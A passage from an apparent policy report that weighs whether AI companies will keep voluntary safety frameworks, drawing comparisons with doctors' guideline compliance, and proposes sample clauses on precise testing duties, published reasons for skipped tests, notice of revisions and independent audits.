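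The optimistic case is that AI companies will follow a voluntary framework more closely than doctors follow guidelines. Many doctors depart from a recommendation because they forget it or do not know it, but a company could not plausibly give either excuse for its decision about a major release. Journalists, staff and courts can also watch six companies much more easily than hundreds of thousands of doctors. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer under scrutiny will sometimes make a real sacrifice. Lawsuits may add to the pressure. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

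AI companies may well do better than doctors at visible, easy steps with a deadline, because only a few managers need to act, and only once. They will probably do worse at duties that could delay a valuable model, because the main obstacle there is competition rather than forgetting. The evidence for this second prediction is thinner, since few such duties have yet come due publicly.

### Drafting choices that follow from the evidence

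Drafters of a voluntary framework can borrow from the agreements made by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Homeland Security Newswire article was written by someone who negotiated these agreements. By law, they must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. A voluntary framework cannot be enforced on its own, but its drafters can do a good deal to meet the other conditions.

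The numbers in these sample clauses are only examples.

| Choice | Sample clause | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duties | "Before each release, outside testers spend at least four weeks trying to make the model escape its test environment." | Moderate for doctors, from one study that compared recommendations; little direct evidence for companies |
| Written reasons for departures | "If the company skips a required test, a named executive publishes the reason before the release." | Good for doctors, from a randomised trial; untested for AI companies |
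| Dated notice of revisions | "A weaker rule takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already in training." | Weak: a few cases from AI companies and no trials |
| Outside checks | "The auditor chooses what to test, repeats some of the company's tests and publishes the findings without needing approval." | Mixed: results in other industries depend on what the auditor measures |

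Precise wording helps even if it does not change behaviour, because two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a company kept its promise. However, a company may respond by promising less, and a fixed rule can be wrong for an unusual case, as the limits on opioid doses were for some patients. Allowing exceptions that are justified in writing reduces the second risk.

The requirement to give a written reason should be permanent, because the gain in the antibiotic trial faded after the prompts stopped. A company should also publish the reasons, because otherwise the executives who depart from the framework may be the only people who read them. Some details will need to stay confidential for security, but the auditor can read those in full.

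UK company rules offer a model for the board committee. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains that, from 2026, boards that apply the country's corporate governance code must declare each year whether their most important controls were effective. They must also describe any that failed and what they are doing about it. A similar declaration from an AI company would make the result of a private meeting public, and later events could contradict it. The UK rule is too new to show whether such statements improve controls, and it has an obvious gap because each board decides which controls are important enough to include.

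Advance notice of revisions makes it harder for a company to protect its record by deleting promises just before they fall due. Ninety days' notice would give staff, customers and officials time to object, and exempting models already in training from the revisions would stop a company from changing a threshold after seeing a worrying test result. Stricter rules can take effect at once. No study shows that notice makes companies keep more promises, but giving it takes little effort.

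Outside checks need the most careful drafting, because a weak audit can make a framework look stronger than it is. The chemical industry's certification scheme had this weakness, and so do the UK rules. UK auditors must consider whether the board's declaration conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit, but they need not say whether the controls work. An AI company with the same arrangement could truthfully say that an outside auditor had read its safety statement, even if nobody outside the company had tested its controls. The auditor's contract should list the controls to test, the models to test them on and the date by which the results must be public.
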